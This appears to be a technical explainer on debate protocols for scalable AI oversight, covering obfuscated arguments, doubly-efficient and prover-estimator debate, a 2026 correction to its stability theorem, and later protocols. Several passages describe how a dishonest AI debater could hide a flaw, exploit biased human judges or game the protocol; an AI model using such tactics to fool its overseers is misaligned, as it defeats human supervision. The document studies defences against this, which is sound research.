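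Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is hard, so Bob's failure to find the factor proves little. They are more worried about arguments in ordinary language, where it may be much harder to explain why an argument is suspicious. They give a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim, F, Alice picks a statement, A, that seems about 50% likely to be true. She claims both A and "if A, then F". One of these must be false, but Bob doesn't know which. She can split each claim again in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

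This recipe doesn't depend on cryptography, but it needs a supply of statements that neither debater can settle. One commenter on the 2024 post suggested that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in certain circumstances, which researchers could learn to recognise. That would make the problem much smaller, but nobody in the discussion had a proof.

### Writing everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by dropping recursion from its main protocol. Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If checking the whole argument takes T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps, even against a liar with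 unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the judge consults the human at most once, however long the argument is.

Alice can't use her trick with N in this game. Each step must be small enough for a human to check, such as a single division, and she would have to write out more than 10³⁰⁰ divisions. Any shorter argument must contain a wrong step, which Bob can find by checking every step.

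The protocol covers any problem for which a human could check a written solution in a polynomial number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extend it to judgements on which people disagree. Suppose a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would call its method clearly flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who call the method clearly flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

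Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long argument. The number of human answers needed therefore grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to individual judgements. If K is 3, changing the probability of every judgement by one percentage point changes the probability of the conclusion by at most three points. The protocol saves human effort only if K is much smaller than √T. Even when K is 1, settling one disputed step would take millions of human answers with the constants in the published protocol. Researchers rarely try to minimise the constants in proofs like this, so a practical version might need far fewer answers.

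The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is the length of the argument. A 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives the example of an AI system that writes software while another reviews it. In a recursive debate, the reviewer might challenge one function, then one step inside it, until the two disagree only about which version of a library is installed. In a doubly-efficient debate, the AI programmer must explain in advance how and why every piece of the code works.

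Debate loses much of its value without recursion. Barnes and Christiano had pointed out that if debaters can write everything down, a model trained to imitate a human could read it all, making debate unnecessary. This slightly understates what debate adds, because the model might make mistakes, whereas debate sends the disputed step to a human.

Debaters often won't be able to write everything down, because justifying the shortcuts an AI system has learned can take an enormous argument. Suppose the AI needs n steps for a computation and the human-checkable version takes n³. A computation of 100,000 steps then becomes an argument of 10¹⁵ steps, which is still polynomial but useless in practice.

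### Trying to bring recursion back

The 2024 post therefore considers a compromise. Alice writes her argument in large steps that an AI system can judge but a human can't. Bob challenges one of them, and Alice expands only that one into steps a human can check. If there are 1,000 large steps and each expands into 1,000 small ones, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million.

But this also brings back obfuscated arguments. Alice can fill the large steps with claims that neither debater can judge, such as the claims about ranges. Bob would have to ask her to expand all of them, and the saving would disappear.

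The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. He multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. He knows the answer, so he can expose her if she bluffs. This works only if Bob can make puzzles that he can solve but that look just like the ones in the debate.

Bob can't always make a solved example. Suppose a puzzle asks for an input that a cryptographic scrambling function turns into a string of zeros. Finding even one such input is hard, so Bob has no example to give. If the puzzle allowed any output, he could make one by choosing an input and running the function on it. A commenter also objected that Alice's copy could answer "I don't know" every time. The team conceded that they didn't know how to make this protocol work, but said they had a different one with better properties. This was probably prover-estimator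 debate, which they published the following year.

### Why not use the theory of interactive proofs?

A complexity theorist might wonder why two AI systems are necessary. In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any PSPACE problem by questioning a single untrusted prover. Theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs.

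The proof turns logic into algebra. If 1 means true and 0 means false, "x and y" becomes x × y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The verifier can then ask about values that have no logical meaning, such as x = 7, for which "not x" is −6. This is useful because two different polynomials can agree at only a few points. If the prover lies about a polynomial of degree 100 and the verifier tests it at a value chosen at random from a billion, the chance of missing the lie is at most one in ten million.

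However, this only works if you know the formula behind a judgement, and nobody has one for a human judge. A person can tell us whether a summary is fair, but we can't evaluate their judgement at x = 7.

A theorem relativises if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle (a black box that answers questions), whatever answers it gives. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2023 paper. Neither does the PCP theorem, which says that a verifier can usefully test a specially encoded proof by reading only three randomly chosen bits. Feige and Kilian's result on competing provers relies on the same kind of algebra as the proofs of these theorems, so a designer of debates with human judges can't simply adopt their method.

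A second AI system can make up for the missing formula. Suppose Alice claims that a person would answer yes to all of 2²⁰⁰ questions, but the person would answer no to one of them. A verifier who can talk only to Alice has almost no chance of finding that question. If Bob, the second system, knows which one it is, he can name it, and a single human answer will show that Alice's claim is false. This argument works for any oracle, but Bob still has to find the question.

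Theorists who want to improve debate should therefore normally look for proofs that relativise. There may be exceptions. For instance, a company would probably train a model to imitate its judges, and that model does have a formula, although an enormous one. But a proof about the model would apply to human judgement only to the extent that the imitation was accurate.

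## How does prover-estimator debate work, and what has been proved about it?

In the earlier recursive debates, Bob lost if he couldn't find the false subclaim in Alice's argument. In prover-estimator debate, Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to point to a probability that is wrong. If the argument has a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can spread his doubt over all the subclaims, and Alice can't point to a wrong probability.

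*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a program written as one enormous function. The reviewer can be fairly sure that the program has bugs without knowing where they are, and the programmer may not know either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025. In a version dated 23 July 2026, they corrected an error in the main theorem, which required changing the definition of stability.

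### One round

Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol then draws yes or no at random, using Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer. If she answered yes and Bob said 0.7, she has a 70% chance of earning the reward. She also says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.

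Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims. A rule turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim, such as "the claim is true if all the subclaims are true".
2. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. He can also say how they depend on each other, for example that two of them are either both true or both false.
3. The protocol applies the rule to Bob's probabilities. The result is an implied probability for the current claim, which the protocol compares with the estimate Bob gave for that claim earlier.
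4. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the debate recurses.

Alice's reward in a round is

stake × direction × (implied probability − earlier estimate)

where the direction is 1 if she said the earlier estimate was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 0.3, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 0.7. Alice gains 0.4 times the stake if she said that 0.3 was too low, and loses the same amount if she said it was too high. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

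By the last round, the claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The human judgement oracle's answer, 1 for true or 0 for false, replaces the implied probability in the formula. The stakes rise each round so that a gain at the end can outweigh earlier losses.

A copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate provides the evidence for this last judgement. Using the copy this way is a narrow form of cross-examination. Bob never presents a counterargument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that later protocols will restore the exchange of arguments and replies from the original 2018 game.

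### A flaw that nobody can find

Suppose Alice claims that a payment program never charges a customer twice. The program has ten modules, and her claim is true only if all ten work. One is faulty. Both debaters can tell from the program's overall behaviour that something is wrong, but neither has any idea which module is faulty.

Bob gives each module a 0.9 chance of working. If he treats the modules as independent, the chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Alice has to say which estimate is wrong, and in which direction. Suppose she picks module 3 and says 0.9 is too low. Nine times in ten the module works, and she gains 0.1 times the stake. One time in ten it is the faulty one, and she loses 0.9 times the stake. On average she gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying 0.9 is too high reverses the gains and losses, so the average is still zero.

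Bob can do better than 0.35 because he knows that exactly one module is faulty. He can give each of the ten modules a probability of 0.1 of being the only faulty one. Each module still has a 0.9 chance of working, but the chance that all ten work is now zero. This also keeps his estimates consistent. If he had first said that Alice's claim was certainly false and then treated the modules as independent, she could have said that his first estimate was too low and collected 0.35 times the stake.

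The same method works against Alice's argument that a product of two secret primes is itself prime. Bob gives each of her million claims a probability of 0.999999, and Alice can at best break even.

### When the argument is true

But Bob can also use this tactic against a true argument. Suppose all ten modules work and Alice knows it. Bob again insists that exactly one is faulty and gives each a 0.9 chance of working. This gives Alice's claim a probability of zero, although each estimate is off by only 0.1. She can challenge any of them and win, but she gains only 0.1 times the stake.

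Some arguments are much harder to undermine in this way. In a second invented example, eleven laboratories have independently tested a new training method, and Alice's conclusion requires only that most of the results be sound. All eleven are sound, and Bob gives each a 0.9 probability of being sound. If he treats them as independent, he gives the conclusion a probability of about 0.9997.

A dishonest Bob might claim instead that the results tend to fail together. At worst, he can claim a probability of about 0.18 that six of them are wrong at once. Each result still has a 0.9 chance of being sound, but the conclusion's probability falls to 0.82. He can't lower that probability further, because his own estimates imply 1.1 wrong results on average, and 1.1 divided by 6 is about 0.18.

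Stability measures this difference. A subclaim's marginal probability is its overall chance of being true, whatever happens to the other subclaims. If no marginal probability is off by more than ε, then in a ρ-stable argument the probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρ × ε. Formally, let z be the answers to the subclaims, z* the correct answers, and M the rule that turns them into a conclusion. The argument is ρ-stable if

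|P(M(z) = 1) − M(z*)| ≤ ρ · maxᵢ |P(zᵢ = 1) − zᵢ*|

for every joint distribution of z, which means however Bob makes the subclaims depend on each other. The majority of eleven has ρ = 11/6, or about 1.8. The ten modules have ρ = 10.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that a machine can check in T steps with the help of the human judgement oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write this class as NTIME(T) ∩ coNTIME(T), with the oracle added to both. It resembles NP, except that NP requires a proof only for yes answers. One such question is "Does this number have a prime factor below a million?" A list of the number's prime factors settles it either way, though finding the list may be very hard.

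Because the debate is recursive, nobody has to write out the full proof.

Let s be the stake in the opening draw and R Alice's total reward. Ignoring small error terms, the theorem has two parts.

**Completeness.** Suppose that, for most questions, Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it correctly. Then she has a strategy for those questions with an average reward of

E[R] ≥ s

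against any Bob, however much computing power he has.

**Soundness.** For any strategy that Alice uses, and any small margin η, there is a Bob who limits her to

E[R] ≤ s · P(Alice's answer is correct) + η

on average over the questions. He needs more computation than Alice, but only by a factor that theorists count as modest.

Alice can earn s if she is honest, but at most about 0.6s if she is right only 60% of the time.

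Only the completeness result assumes stability. If Alice has only unstable arguments, Bob can defeat them even when they are true, but he can defeat false arguments whether or not they are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a requirement for usefulness and not for safety. The protocol rejects every unstable argument because it has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones.

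Alice's ability to answer her own subclaims also matters. A reader of the 2025 announcement asked which claims might have no stable argument, and Irving's answer explains why this condition is there. The algebra behind IP = PSPACE can turn one question into a huge number of related ones, which would look like a lot of independent evidence but wouldn't help Alice if she couldn't answer the new questions.

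### Why honesty pays

If Bob lies about the main claim, he must either keep lying until the human judgement contradicts him or start telling the truth before then and contradict himself. Alice is rewarded in both cases. The calculation is simplest if the stake grows by a factor of ρ each round.

Suppose Alice's conclusion about the training method is true, and Bob gives it a probability of only 0.2. She earns 0.2s on average from the opening draw. She says that his estimate is too low and presents the eleven results. Bob has two main options:

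- He can be honest about the results. They imply that the conclusion is certain, which contradicts his 0.2, and Alice gains 0.8s.
- He can stay consistent with his 0.2. The conclusion is then off by 0.8, so at least one of the results must be off by 0.8 ÷ 11/6, or about 0.44. Alice picks it, and a human confirms that it is sound. The stake has grown to 11/6 × s, so she again gains 0.8s.

She ends up with s either way. If Bob mixes the two, the gains still add up to at least 0.8s, because avoiding a loss in one round adds an equal loss in the next.

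With the ten modules, Bob can reach 0.2 by giving each a 0.92 chance of working and saying that no two fail together. Alice can then gain only 0.08 times the last stake. For her total to reach s, the last stake would have to be ten times the first.

The required growth compounds with each level of the argument, so over six levels the last stake must be ρ⁶ times the first. That is about 38 times for majorities of eleven, and a million times for arguments in which ten subclaims must all hold. If the last stake is 1, honesty is worth 1/38 in the first case and a millionth in the second.

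With ρ = 10, the debate therefore gives a signal no stronger than a human check of one of the tree's million endpoints, chosen at random. With majorities, the signal is still 1/38 for a tree with eleven branches, which has about 1.8 million endpoints, so the recursion is worthwhile because of stability.

The most obvious way to split a proof doesn't have this property. Alice can divide a proof of T steps into two halves, both of which must be correct, then divide each half again, and so on. Every split has ρ = 2, and reaching a single step takes log₂ T splits, so honesty is worth only 1/T.

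### Building a Bob

Soundness is harder to prove, because Bob has to avoid losing to arguments whose flaws he can't find. The proof uses computational indistinguishability, the idea behind pseudorandomness. Two sources of data are indistinguishable to someone if no test within that person's computing power gives noticeably different results on them.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and Alice has no way to predict which. If a forecaster says "30%" every morning, no test available to Alice can distinguish the real weather from random draws from his forecast, even though he knows nothing specific about tomorrow. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced this property in 2021 and called it outcome indistinguishability. Bob's forecasts for Alice's subclaims need to have the same property. Alice can then gain at most a small amount, δ, from his errors in each comparison.

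Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct such a Bob by playing Alice against herself:

1. Bob starts out knowing nothing and gives every combination of answers the same probability.
2. They look for a test, built from Alice's own strategy, that tells Bob's probabilities from the truth by at least δ on average.
3. If there is one, they use its results to shift Bob's probabilities towards the truth.
4. They repeat this until no such test is left.

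The process must end because each shift brings Bob at least a fixed amount closer to the truth, and he started only a limited distance away. With q subclaims there are 2^q combinations of answers, and the number of shifts is at most a constant times 2^q/δ². The finished Bob is a small program that calls Alice's strategy many times and combines the results.

However, nobody could run this process on a hard question, because the second step compares Bob with the truth, and if the truth were available there would be no need for a debate. The construction proves that a suitable Bob exists and isn't too large, but a company would have to hope that ordinary training produces one.

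Bob is also "comparable" to Alice only in a theorist's sense. His size grows roughly as

q · 4^q · n/δ²

where n is the length of the question. The factor 4^q appears because he has to keep track of every combination of answers, and work out the shifts for each. With ten subclaims and δ = 0.01, 4^q/δ² is already about ten billion. Theorists treat q as a fixed number, so this factor doesn't grow with the length of the question. A trained network might also need far less, since the bound covers the worst case. But the theorem alone gives a company little reason to expect that two models of similar size will do.

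Even with a Bob like this, the judge can't always tell who is right on a given question. In the payment program example, Alice gains a little nine times in ten even though her claim is false. The guarantee holds only on average, which is enough to shape behaviour over many rounds of training but not to show that any single answer is correct.

### Why Alice leads

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, responds to it. The leader chooses the strategy that does best given the follower's response. In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the leader and Bob is the follower.

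This order matches the two halves of the theorem. An honest Alice can commit to her strategy in advance because it works against every Bob. Bob can't commit in advance because he is built from the particular Alice he faces, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a single small Bob who beats every Alice. This suggests giving Bob time during training to catch up after each change in Alice.

The two bounds together limit how often Alice is wrong at equilibrium. If neither player could gain more than α by changing strategy, her error rate is at most

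(η + 2α)/s

Suppose a company wants an error rate of 1%. Then η + 2α can be at most about 0.00026 if s = 1/38, and at most 0.00000001 if s is a millionth. Bob's size grows as 1/η², so he would have to be about 700 million times as large in the second case, other things being equal. An unstable argument therefore requires more resources for both training and estimation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a company could use Alice's average reward to check whether training had worked. If the reward falls clearly below s, she is either making mistakes or using arguments that are too unstable. But a high reward is weak evidence that training worked unless Bob is strong, because Alice could earn just as much by exploiting the errors of a badly trained estimator.

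### The correction

In the 2025 protocol, Bob estimated the probability of each subclaim in turn. The protocol drew a random answer to each subclaim, and his later estimates could depend on those answers. His estimates were therefore conditional probabilities, such as "result 2 has a 50% chance of being wrong if result 1 is wrong", rather than marginal ones, such as "result 2 has a 10% chance of being wrong".

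The original definition of stability limited how much the conclusion could change when every conditional probability changed by less than ε. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities instead. The two definitions can give very different results, as the earlier examples show for errors of up to 0.1 in each estimate.

| Argument | Largest error in the conclusion, old definition | Largest error in the conclusion, corrected definition |
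|---|---|---|
| At least six of eleven results must be sound | 0.0003 | 0.18 |
| All ten modules must work | 0.65 | 1 |

The old definition considered only a Bob whose estimate for each result stays close to the truth, whatever the answers to the earlier ones. The Bob who says that six results fail together doesn't qualify, because if the first result is wrong, he puts the chance that the second is wrong at one half. Debate allows him to say this, but the old definition excluded him, so it made a majority of eleven look several hundred times more stable than it is.

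Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the paper. The soundness proof doesn't use stability, so the error affected only the guarantee that an honest Alice can win.

The 2025 version of that promise was very strong. It required ρ = 1/2, so errors would halve at each step up the argument. For a question of length n, honest play would then earn at least (1 − ε)/n, even if the full proof took nᶜ steps for some fixed power c. If the question had length 1,000 and the proof had a billion steps, the training signal would be about one in a thousand, compared with one in a billion from having a human check a random step. At equilibrium, Alice would answer correctly with probability greater than 1 − 4ε.

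Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 for any argument that can fail, so it can't be 1/2. Suppose some pattern of answers to the subclaims would overturn the conclusion. Bob can give that pattern a probability of 0.1, which leaves each subclaim off by at most 0.1 and the conclusion off by 0.1. Errors may stay the same size or grow between the subclaims and the conclusion, but they can't be guaranteed to shrink, so a deep argument has to allow for them at every level.

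The 2025 preprint also contained a theorem on how Alice can build stable arguments. If every human judgement in a proof has enough independent evidence behind it, she can replace each judgement with a majority vote and repeat the voting at every level. John von Neumann used a similar method in 1956 to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The theorem gave ρ = 1/2, so it depended on the old definition. Majority votes still help, as the eleven-results example shows, but they can't reduce errors in the way the theorem stated if Bob can claim that the pieces of evidence fail together.

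The earlier bounds were less practical than they looked. They allowed the number of subclaims per round to grow as c · (8/ε)ᶜ, which is about 12,800 for ε = 0.1 and c = 2, ignoring constants. Bob's size also contains the factor 4^q.

### What stability rules out

Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments with Christiano, praised the technical work in reply to the 2025 announcement but didn't think it should change many minds about the problem. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. In her view, it was already possible to be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the difficulty was recognising the honest ones. She didn't think the new protocol solved her original examples. She also found the title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading. She believed it would change in the next version, but the 2026 version has the same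 title, although its abstract uses the weaker word "mitigate".

Pfau asked Barnes to explain, because he thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should find the result significant. Theorists previously had no recursive protocol in which a Bob of limited size could provably avoid losing to an argument that neither side understood. But Barnes is right that the protocol achieves this by rejecting a large class of good arguments. She pointed out that the original definition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. Under the corrected definition, such arguments have a large ρ, so the protocol can handle them if they are short, but the signal weakens quickly as they get longer.

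Alice needs only one stable argument for each true answer, and training should push her to find it. For a program, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that she provide enough overlapping tests to be convincing even if Bob doubts any one of them. That seems achievable for some software. Pfau proposed a harder case, in which the question is whether a textbook's proof of theorem X uses theorem Y, and the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. The debaters have to argue about what would make a proof natural, and he found it unclear what independent evidence would look like. If Alice relies on several pieces of evidence, somebody also has to know whether they are independent.

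Another reader of the announcement asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide a flaw from a similar Bob who can see her reasoning or her context. But if Alice is a stronger or very different model, he expected her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

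Bias in the human judges could also help Alice. The commenter Charlie Steiner imagined people who rate claims as more probable when the wording is positive. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to make the human judgements inconsistent. Bob would then lose either by disagreeing with the humans or by contradicting himself. Irving suggested that a different protocol might resist some kinds of systematic bias. Work on new protocols continues, for instance in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

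## What did the agenda ask about debate, and what has been answered?

The agenda lists ten questions about improving debate protocols. Most concern the June 2025 version of prover-estimator debate, which contained the mistaken definition of stability, so the July 2026 correction changed what some of the answers would look like. Four papers from 2026 are also relevant to the list. One of them, from October, replaces Bob's probabilities with random checks.

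| What the agenda asked | After the correction |
|---|---|
| Can Bob be smaller, or does he have to be this large? | Open; unstable arguments now need a much larger Bob |
| Does building Bob take exponential time, and is stability the right condition? | The running time is open; a complaint about the old definition is moot |
| Can the players manage with less computing power? | Open |
| Can counterarguments and cross-examination return? | Open |
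| Can Alice be less accurate? | Open; she has to know the answer to every subclaim |
| What about steps that are bound to be unstable? | Easier, because the theorem now allows them at a price |
| Is there a threshold theorem for arguments in ordinary language? | Impossible without a limit on the correlations Bob can claim |
| Can a protocol prevent exploration hacking? | Open |
| Can Bob block questions that exploit systematic human error? | Open |
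| Are there Bayesian versions? | Open |

### Cost

In the corrected theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob's size is at most a constant times

q · 8^q · n · d² / η²

where q is the number of subclaims in a round, n the length of the question, d the number of rounds and η the extra reward that a dishonest Alice can still collect. The agenda asks researchers to remove one of these factors or prove that it has to be there.

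A factor of 2^q in Bob's size may be easy to remove. The construction of Bob needs only 4^q. The proof multiplies this by 2^q to allow for writing out the probability of every combination of answers, but the construction seems to have worked out those probabilities already. With ten subclaims, removing the factor would make Bob about a thousand times smaller.

The factor d²/η² arises because Bob's errors can add up over the rounds, so each round has to be about 2d times as accurate as the whole debate, and halving an error takes four times as many adjustments. For an error rate of 1% with six levels of majority votes among eleven results, η is about 1/3,800, and 1/η² is about 14 million. A proof with 1/η instead of 1/η² would make Bob smaller by a factor of about 3,800. A proof that no smaller Bob can succeed would also be useful, because researchers would then know to look for a different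 protocol.

The agenda also asks whether building Bob must take exponential time, as it can with the published method, which requires knowing the truth. The AI Security Institute thinks this is probably unavoidable and asks for a proof, a counterexample, or natural assumptions under which polynomial time is enough. In the same question, it criticises the conditional probabilities in the old definition of stability, which the correction has removed.

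### Form

In prover-estimator debate, Bob never argues. The agenda calls for a protocol in which he can respond with his own arguments, and ideally cross-examine Alice, without reintroducing obfuscated arguments.

In the example of the payment program with one faulty module out of ten, Bob might notice that the program goes wrong around midnight. The published protocol only lets him lower the probability for the module that handles dates. With counterarguments, he could describe a payment at 23:59 that the program charges twice, and the debate could continue about that payment. This is difficult because Bob must also avoid losing to a false argument when he has noticed nothing specific. An answer would be a protocol with theorems covering both situations.

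### Assumptions

In the corrected proof, Alice must know the answer to every subclaim so that she can pursue Bob's largest error. A better theorem might hold even if she is wrong about one in fifty subclaims, or if she pursues a large error without being sure it is the largest.

Most arguments also contain a step that the whole argument depends on. If a client asks for a "safe" bridge, Alice has to decide what "safe" means before she can offer evidence, and if she gets this wrong, all her evidence is useless. The 2025 theorems treated such steps as known to everyone, including Bob. AISI calls this unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It expects accidental misreadings to do less harm than deliberate ones, and would like a theorem showing that a protocol needs less stability if it only has to prevent deliberate mistakes.

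The correction helps here because the theorem no longer requires errors to halve at every step. Suppose Alice's conclusion needs a correct reading of the question and at least six sound results out of eleven. The fragile reading raises ρ by 1, from about 1.8 to 2.8. The published protocol uses a single ρ for the whole debate, so over six levels the reward for honesty would fall from 1/38 to 1/517. The proof seems to work equally well with a separate ρ for each level. If so, a single fragile level would reduce the reward only to 1/59.

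AISI also asks for a threshold theorem for pieces of evidence, analogous to von Neumann's result for circuits with unreliable parts. The correction lets Bob claim that any pieces of evidence fail together, so the theorem would need to limit the correlations he can claim, perhaps by requiring him to give evidence for them. The difficulty would then be deciding whether evidence is independent, which the agenda covers in a separate set of questions.

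The Bayesian question concerns systems that work out how probable a statement is given the evidence, such as one that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. Fifty linked yes-or-no facts have about a quadrillion possible combinations, and in general even simple Bayesian calculations take exponential time. AISI therefore suggests a weaker goal, such as outcome indistinguishability, which Bob's estimates satisfy in prover-estimator debate. None of the four papers from 2026 offers a Bayesian protocol with that guarantee.

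### Random checks instead of probabilities

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a protocol that handles the same arguments as prover-estimator debate but doesn't ask Bob for probabilities. Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen, who had corrected the earlier theorem, wrote it with Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported Li with a grant, and a US National Science Foundation institute supported Xun. The paper doesn't cite the agenda, so it probably grew out of the correction.

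Each round has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and answers yes or no to each.
2. Bob works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one.

At the bottom, Alice wins if her answer matches the human judgement.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of finding a false answer. If Alice had said that only 50 do, one false answer could be enough to change the result, and Bob would have only a 2% chance of finding it. The argument with 50 studies has ρ = 50, so Alice would lose immediately if the limit on ρ were any lower.

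For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that the weights in every set of subclaims that could overturn the conclusion add up to at least 1. He keeps the total weight as small as possible. Complexity theorists call this minimum total the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals ρ. Bob then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, Alice's false answers form one of these sets, so he picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

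For example, if Alice's conclusion needs a correct reading of the question and six sound results out of eleven, the reading gets a weight of 1 and each result gets 1/6. Bob checks the reading 35% of the time and each result 6% of the time.

With d levels, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For six levels, each taking the majority of eleven results, that is 1 in 38, so 173 debates would expose a false answer 99% of the time. An honest Alice wins all of them if the judges make no mistakes. If the judges made random mistakes 1% of the time, she would win all 173 only about 18% of the time. A company would then have to compare how often she loses with how often a liar would lose.

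One theoretical advantage of this protocol is that it works for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate works only on average. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary, but four of those six authors now have a protocol that doesn't need one. The second advantage is that honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob's strategy therefore no longer depends on the particular Alice he faces, so a company needn't keep retraining him as she changes.

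### Why nobody can do much better

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also contains a lower bound. Suppose two worlds differ only in a few of the human judgements at the bottom of the argument, and Alice's answer is right in one world but wrong in the other. In the world where it is wrong, she can say exactly what an honest Alice would say in the other, so Bob and the judge can catch her only by checking one of the judgements that differ.

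However someone chooses what to check, the proof constructs a second world that differs in the places they are least likely to look. If they check m judgements, their chance of noticing a difference is at most m/ρᵈ. To be right 99% of the time in both worlds, they need at least 38 checks for the majorities, and about 980,000 if ten subclaims must all hold at each of six levels.

These checks include both Bob's and the judge's consultations. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge needs only one human answer, but Bob first has to go through the whole argument. The bound therefore limits how far Bob and the judge can reduce their combined consultations. A company could still use very little human time if Bob had a cheap and accurate model of human judgement.

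The bound holds even if Bob and the judge can say anything they like to Alice, so counterarguments and cross-examination can't reduce the number of checks in this model. They might still help in practice, because the model assumes Bob has no idea in advance where the flaw is, whereas a real Bob might have noticed, for example, that the payment program fails around midnight. A protocol that brought back counterarguments would have to use that kind of knowledge to improve on random checks.

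The new protocol also makes several of the agenda's questions less important. Nobody has to build Bob by an exponential-time method, and his size doesn't depend on η. With ten subclaims he considers at most 1,024 sets, and for simple rules such as a majority vote he can use a formula. Alice no longer chooses where the debate goes, though she still has to know the answer to every subclaim. Stability, in its corrected form, is necessary as long as debate treats human judgement as a black box.

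But Beth Barnes's objection to prover-estimator debate applies here too. The protocol defeats an obfuscated argument about the factors of a huge number because the argument is too sensitive, but an honest proof with a million essential steps is also too sensitive, so it fails as well.

### Doing without Bob

In the new protocol, Bob never has to know which of Alice's answers are false. If the rule for combining the subclaims is explicit, a simple program could do his job. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), all at MIT, ask more generally whether a judge can manage with a single AI system. They object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. They were responding to AISI's alignment team, which had written that a result on interactive proofs must relativise (hold for any oracle) to be relevant to AI safety.

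No single-prover protocol can meet this requirement when the result depends on every human answer. Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the answers changes.

Suppose an AI system assesses a long contract using 10,000 human judgements, and its verdict would stay the same if any 1% of them changed. If the verdict is wrong, more than 1% of the judgements it reports must be false. A random sample of 459 would then include at least one false judgement 99% of the time.

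Checking that the system asked the right questions is harder. It might ask whether clause 40 is fair given that the contract counts as a lease, but whether it counts as a lease may depend on more earlier answers than the judge has time to retrace. In the protocol, the system first sends checksums, which are short summaries of its questions and answers. It then has to prove that the questions it reveals follow from the earlier answers and match the checksums, so it can't make up a convenient history afterwards.

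The number of human judgements needed is roughly the number of levels of dependent questions divided by ε. If the judge only has to be safe from liars limited to polynomial-time computation, this falls to about 1/ε, or 100 in the contract example, ignoring constants.

This idea is close to the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which points out that a robust computation has a ρ of at most about 1/ε. The main difference is that Chen and colleagues require a full description of the computation at the start, while Alice can build her argument as the debate goes on. Their prover also has to carry out the whole computation, so the protocol doesn't recover the main benefit of recursion.

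Chen and colleagues also show that the judge needs only one query if the oracle follows a simple algebraic formula. This result could apply to a database that someone trustworthy has encoded in this way, but human judgement has no such formula.

### How much the judge has to read

The agenda asks about the resources debaters need, but human time may be scarcer. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the question and the debate a judge has to read. Two of its six authors worked at AISI when it came out in February 2026, and the paper lists no grant.

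They prove that if debate can settle a problem at all, the judge needs to read at most a constant times log n bits, where n is the length of the question. The problems a judge can settle by reading so few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some extra information that depends only on the length of the question.

The proof shifts the judge's work to the debaters:

1. Alice and Bob hold an ordinary debate.
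2. Alice writes out every step of the calculation that the judge would have used to decide who won.
3. Bob names a step that he says is wrong.
4. The judge reads which step Bob named, along with the step's two inputs and its output, and checks it.

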